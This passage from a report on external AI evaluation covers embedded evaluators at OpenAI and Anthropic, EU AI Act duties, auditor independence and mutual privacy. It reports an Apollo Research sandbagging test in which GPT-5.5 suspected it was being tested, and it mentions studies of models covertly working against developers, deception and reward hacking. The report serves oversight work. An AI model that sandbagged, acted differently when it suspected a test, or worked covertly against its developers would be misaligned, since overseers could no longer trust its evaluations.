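Access to a model's reasoning has also changed how evaluators interpret test results. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It led the model to understand that high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove its abilities. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. OpenAI cites these signs, which a reviewer who saw only the answers would have missed, as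 a reason for caution about the result.

Reviews can also cover several companies at once, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their reasoning, and information about how it monitored its own use of AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

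### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk* to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations falls into this group by default. The Code of Practice adds that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means. A vendor that builds an auditor on another company's model may have no such duty for the auditor itself.

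Illinois's SB 315 calls for audits from 2028, so nobody can judge its results yet. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry could help the airline find out who an auditor is, but being listed wouldn't show that a particular audit was sound.

### The pledges on embedded evaluators

The most extensive access so far comes from voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

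Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. The argument is sound for that incident, because the agents were running in an internal evaluation. But Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome, because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator.

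Both companies have since begun to act. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine:

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Announced terms |
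|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Employee-like access; METR will publish the results |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
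| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's project comes closest to validating diagnostics, because it examines how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see selected tests, many transcripts and the reasoning of a handful of models. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

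Two other terms partly offset these restrictions. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so outsiders will know about some of the gaps even though they can't fill them. It will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's access is also limited to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and OpenAI chooses which employees the team can speak to. OpenAI can withhold information for security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because it is unfavourable.

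In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Judging by the published terms, this criticism is correct, at least for Transluce. The announcements describe access and plans but no findings. Transluce's six weeks began in early December, so its work should run until about mid-January 2027.

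### Independence, leaks and the evaluators' own secrets

An evaluator who depends on a company for money or access may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A favourable report from Accenture will be less convincing than the same report from a firm without such ties, though the ties don't show that Accenture's work will be biased.

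Refusing payment makes an auditor only partly independent. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body that audits the auditors. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude from their confidential panel anyone who had worked with the company in the previous five years. The pool of qualified reviewers is already small, so strict rules could leave too few people to do the work.

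Employees also need to be able to speak to evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may learn less from interviews than the formal terms of access suggest.

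Companies have reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator could reveal how to get past a safeguard, or unintentionally carry knowledge from one developer to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, records of every file evaluators open, and on-site rooms for the most sensitive documents. These measures are common in other industries and reduce the risk without eliminating it. They also take staff time at the company under review.

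Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Suppose the airline hires a specialist who has written 500 new false claims to test the vendor's auditor. If the specialist sends them to the vendor's server, the vendor can record them and train the auditor's next version on them. If the vendor instead gives the specialist the auditor to keep the tests private, it risks exposing its design.

Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a position paper in which Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue that outside evaluation of proprietary systems needs *mutual privacy*, meaning protection for both sides. An enclave could provide it by running the vendor's auditor on the specialist's claims and releasing only the agreed results. Until such systems are practical at scale, the specialist could write a new set of claims for each test. That adds work to every review, and the vendor will still have seen examples of how the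 specialist designs a test.
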